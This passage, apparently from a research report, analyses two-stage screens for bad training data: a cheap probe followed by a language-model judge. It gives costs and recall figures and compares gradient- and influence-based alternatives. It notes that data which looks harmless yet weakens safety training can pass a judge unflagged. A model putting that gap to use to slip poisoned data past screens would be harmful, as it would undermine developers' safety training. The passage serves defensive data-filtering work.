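A developer could shortlist examples using a score that takes little compute, then have a judge review only the shortlist. If the shortlist contains a share r₁ of the bad examples, and the judge flags a share r₂ of those, the recall of the whole screen is r₁ × r₂. This can't exceed r₁, because the judge doesn't review bad examples left off the shortlist.

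The table assumes a million examples, of which 1% are bad. It combines Goodfire's prices with the error rates of Rosser and Lee's probe and judge on risky financial advice, and assumes that the judge is equally accurate on and off the shortlist. The last two rows use a lower threshold for the probe and assume that its scores for good and bad examples follow bell curves of equal width.

| Screen | Examples the judge reads | Cost | Bad examples caught |
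|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1,000,000 | $1,320 | 97.3% |
| Probe with 76.4% recall, then judge | 241,000 | $400 | 74.3% |
| Probe with 95% recall, then judge | 586,000 | $850 | 92.4% |
| Probe with 99% recall, then judge | 815,000 | $1,160 | 96.3% |

The cheapest version costs less than a third as much as the judge alone but misses about 2,570 bad examples instead of 270. It also removes fewer good examples, because both scores must flag an example before the screen removes it, and precision rises from 27% to 54%. Recovering most of the lost recall uses up most of the savings, so this probe would be a poor first stage for a developer who needs to catch nearly every bad example.

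The developer can check the first stage by having the judge read a random sample of the examples that the probe passed over. In the cheapest version, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 31 bad examples. The judge would flag about 30 of these and about 270 good ones, so a person would still have to read about 300 examples to estimate how many bad ones the probe had missed.

A language-model judge is the wrong second stage when the bad data looks harmless. If a gradient score shortlists ordinary-looking examples that weaken safety training, the judge may rate them harmless and return them to the training set. Reviewing a projection shortlist with an influence function avoids this problem. By Kowal and colleagues' timings, projecting 1,000 examples and computing influence for the top 200 would take about 290 seconds, compared with 1,161 for computing influence on all 1,000, excluding any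 time spent on the Hessian. But the two rankings agree only moderately, so the shortlist might miss some of the most influential examples.

None of the removal experiments compared a two-stage screen of this kind with each of its stages alone. Goodfire used a text-pattern search followed by GPT-5-mini to collect test prompts, not to filter training data. Pan and colleagues' DABUF comes closer, but it applies its gradient score to the whole dataset rather than only to the examples its safety classifier flagged, so the classifier's recall does not directly cap the final screen's recall.
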